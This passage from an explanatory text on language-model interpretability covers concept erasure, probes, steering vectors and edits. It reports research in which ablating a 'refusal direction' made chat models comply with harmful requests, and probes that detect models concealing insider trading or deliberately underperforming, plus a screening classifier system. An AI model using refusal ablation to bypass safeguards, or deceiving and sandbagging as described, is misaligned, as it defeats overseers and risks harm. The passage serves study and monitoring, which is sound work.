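| Woman, surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Man, surgeon | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Woman, teacher | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Man, teacher | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

After LEACE, the two surgeons coincide and so do the two teachers, so gender is gone and profession is intact. After one step of INLP, a surgeon and a teacher coincide, while the other two people still differ in gender. A second step would remove the only remaining dimension and all the information left in it.

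Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both erasers. The table gives the accuracy of word prediction in per cent:

| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
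| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results were no evidence that the model uses them. LEACE always did more damage than its control. When the researchers added the correct labels back to the hidden states and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose above 96 per cent for all three properties. BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points instead of 87.

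### Removing parts of speech from every layer

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to the input of every layer in larger language models, erasing parts of speech from each layer before running the next. They measured the loss on new text in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction:

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
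| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech removed with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

This is good evidence that the models depend on something LEACE removes, but the size of the effect is unreliable. A model without part-of-speech information could still use how common each token is to make predictions. After the erasure, Pythia 12B did worse than it would have using token frequency alone, so part of its loss must come from malfunction in the layers that received altered inputs. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a few random directions carry only a tiny share of the variation in a hidden state, whereas class means often differ along directions in which hidden states vary a lot. A stricter control would remove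 directions with as much variance as those LEACE removes.

A probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the information matters most. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers. After an early erasure, later layers may be able to recover the information from other tokens or from nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves behind.

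Correlated properties remain a problem even for LEACE. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied image models with two yes-or-no labels, one that users are allowed to predict and one that should stay private. They prove that if the labels are associated, an eraser that hides the private label from linear predictors both overall and within each class of the permitted label must also remove all linear information about the permitted label. In chest X-rays, for example, chest tubes are associated with collapsed lungs. After LEACE erased information about the tube, classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear predictions of the diagnosis got worse. Erasing parts of speech from a language model could similarly remove information about correlated properties, and the resulting damage would look like evidence that the model relies on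 parts of speech.

### Probes as detectors

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. For example, a deception detector works if it scores honest and deceptive answers differently, including in the cases where people rely on it. The probe's direction doesn't have to cause the deception.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built such a detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers. The researchers considered this promising but not good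 enough for a robust defence.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how common deception is. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then 100,000 answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 1,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten alarms is genuine. A change in the type of deception can be a bigger problem. The factual truth probes of Ying and colleagues, also trained on a version of Llama 3.3 70B, performed close to chance on sycophantic lies.

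Anthropic reduces false alarms by combining linear probes with separate classifier models. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that screens all conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information and passes suspicious ones to classifiers that use more compute. The whole system refused 0.05 per cent of real user traffic, but that figure doesn't give the error rate of a linear probe on its own.

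### The refusal direction

If a model uses a direction, removing or adding that direction should change the model's behaviour. In the best-known example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones. This gave one candidate vector r for each layer and token position between the instruction and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate that changed refusals most effectively on separate instructions without otherwise changing the model much.

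They used this vector in two ways. To suppress refusals, they removed its direction from the hidden states at every layer and position,

h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. To cause refusals, they added r to the hidden states at one layer. With the direction removed, the models complied with many harmful requests that they had previously refused. With r added, they also refused harmless ones. Asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B answered that yoga could be dangerous.

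The researchers chose r for its effect on behaviour, so its success is less surprising than if they had chosen it for classification accuracy. But the effects also held for instructions not used in the selection, and one direction is a tiny part of the space. This is much better evidence that the model uses r than a probe's accuracy would be. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, removing r from Llama 2 7B let 80 per cent of harmful requests succeed without the model's standard system prompt, but only 23 per cent with it.

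As Yao and colleagues point out, the two experiments use r as two different kinds of object. Its length matters when the researchers add it but not when they remove its direction. Neither experiment shows that hidden states encode a degree of refusal that a linear formula can recover. Showing this would require a test like the birth-year edit described earlier, which predicts how much the answer changes.

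### Different directions with the same effect

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something that a language model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost orthogonal. Yet steering with any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the steering strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

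Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the tendency to refuse depends on a linear readout w·h. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the readout by

α(w·v)

Any vector with a positive dot product with w therefore increases refusals, and a larger α can compensate for a smaller dot product. Successful steering shows that the model responds to a component of v, but not that the model itself adds v when it refuses.

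Removing directions was more informative. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models refused far fewer harmful requests but still declined 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from all 11 sets together suppressed refusals much more broadly. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for harmfulness. The model may therefore still represent a request as harmful when a prompt prevents it from refusing.

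Steering works poorly for some behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. Earlier work had found that such vectors often help on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some questions.

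Two properties of the training examples predicted more reliable steering: the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and the hidden states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average difference. An average can hide conflicting differences. For example, (2, 1) and (−1, 1) average to (0.5, 1), but the first increases the first coordinate and the second decreases it. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Braun also found that different kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but had similar success, much like the refusal vectors.

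### Edits through a dormant pathway

Even a precise edit that produces the predicted output may not work in the way the model does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

2h₂ + h₃

The output is therefore x, and all the information reaches it through h₃. The first coordinate also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second coordinate would affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

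The hidden state for the input 1 is (1, 0, 1). If we replace its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component for the input 5, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit used the value of h₁ to activate h₂ and left h₃ unchanged, even though h₃ is the only coordinate through which the network normally transmits the input. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in language models, when the models completed a sentence with the right name or recalled facts.

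Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of such an illusion is too broad, because explanations that everybody would accept can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in language models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The reply weakens the claim that this kind of edit is generally misleading, but the arithmetic of the example is still correct. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to a change along a direction. It doesn't show that ordinary inputs produce that change, but one can check this by comparing the edited hidden state with those that real inputs produce.

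### Edits with an affine map

The edits that Hernandez and colleagues made with their inverted maps succeeded in 81 per cent of cases on average. They compared these edits with an upper bound they call the oracle, which replaces the subject's entire hidden state with the target subject's. For the relations they plotted, the two success rates rose and fell together from layer to layer. Inserting the object's own vector at the subject's position gave a different pattern, so the edits don't work by simply writing the answer there.

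Both the edits and the oracle became less effective in later layers, often while the maps still predicted the right object. This may be because attention had already copied information about the original subject to other positions. A failed edit at a late layer is therefore weak evidence against the map.

The correlation between edit success and faithfulness was 0.84, with similar results for GPT-2-XL (0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.83). The two scores are clearly related, which suggests that good maps describe the model's own computation, but 0.84 is close to the best case because it depends on the researchers' choice of settings. As noted earlier, the correlation was only 0.74 with the layer and rank that gave the best faithfulness. The researchers also chose the scaling factor β that made the two scores agree best. Without scaling, at β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. Even at β = 0, where the map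 returns the same answer for every subject, it was 0.30, presumably because relations with few possible objects are easier on both tests.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that faithfulness can be misleading, for example when the model and the map both keep returning the same default token. Rohweder and colleagues also found that much of the variation in faithfulness has little to do with the relation. They built a linear readout for each type of subject from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where {} is the subject's name. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the readout's performance on a relation's objects correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of that relation's own map. They infer that a good map mostly reflects what the subject's hidden state already contains.

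### Why edits succeed more often than predictions match

One reason is that an edit leaves the later layers in place to compute the answer. Another is that an edit starts with more information. The researchers supply the target vector o′, taken from the model's output for another subject, while prediction requires finding the right object among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

The constant b also drops out of the edit. Suppose a musician's hidden state is a single number s, and the model answers "guitar" if 2s is positive and "trumpet" if it is negative. A map with the right slope but the wrong constant gives 2s + 1. For a trumpeter at s = −0.3, the model's score is −0.6 but the map's is 0.4, so the map wrongly predicts "guitar". To turn this trumpeter into a guitarist with a score of 0.6, the edit is

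Δs = (0.6 − (−0.6))/2 = 0.6

which moves s to 0.3 and gives exactly the intended score. An error in the constant spoils the prediction but has no effect on the edit. Merullo and colleagues found that maps work just as well when the examples used to build them include facts the model gets wrong. This also suggests that the slope matters more than the particular answers.

Finally, an edit can be inaccurate and still succeed, because only the top token counts. A high causality score is therefore good evidence that the matrix contains directions that change the answer, but it doesn't show that the map is accurate.

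The edit may also succeed by using the dormant pathway. In the tiny network above, the derivative of the output with respect to the hidden state is (0, 2, 1). To change the output from 1 to 5, the pseudoinverse would add (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden state, and the dormant coordinate would account for 3.2 of the output's increase of 4. An edit based on derivatives moves the hidden state most along the directions to which the output is most sensitive, whether or not real subjects differ along them, while the oracle uses only differences between real subjects. Similar success rates therefore don't prove that the edit and the oracle work through the same pathway. Measuring how close the edited vector comes to the target subject's own vector would be a more direct test.

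### The attribute lens

The attribute lens applies an affine map to a hidden state without changing the model's computation, so it can't show whether the model uses what the map finds. In the tests with misleading prompts described earlier, the maps often recovered a fact that GPT-J did not output, which is closer to evidence that the model wasn't using the fact.

The table gives the share of prompts, in per cent, for which the true object was the first guess or among the first three:

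| Kind of prompt | GPT-J, first guess | GPT-J, first three | Lens, first guess | Lens, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice before | 2 | 41 | 54 | 71 |
| Falsehood stated once, with an instruction to repeat it | 3 | 25 | 63 | 78 |

The true object was often among GPT-J's own top three tokens, so its output also contained some information about the fact. The lens made the fact much easier to find, but its top prediction was still wrong for 46 and 37 per cent of the prompts.

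These figures don't show how well the lens would work as a lie detector, because every prompt involved a falsehood and GPT-J would have given the right answer without the distraction. On facts that GPT-J answered correctly, the maps disagreed with it about 41 per cent of the time on average, so treating every disagreement as a sign of a lie would produce many false alarms. The lens also needs a separate map for each relation, so its user has to know in advance what kind of fact the model might be getting wrong.
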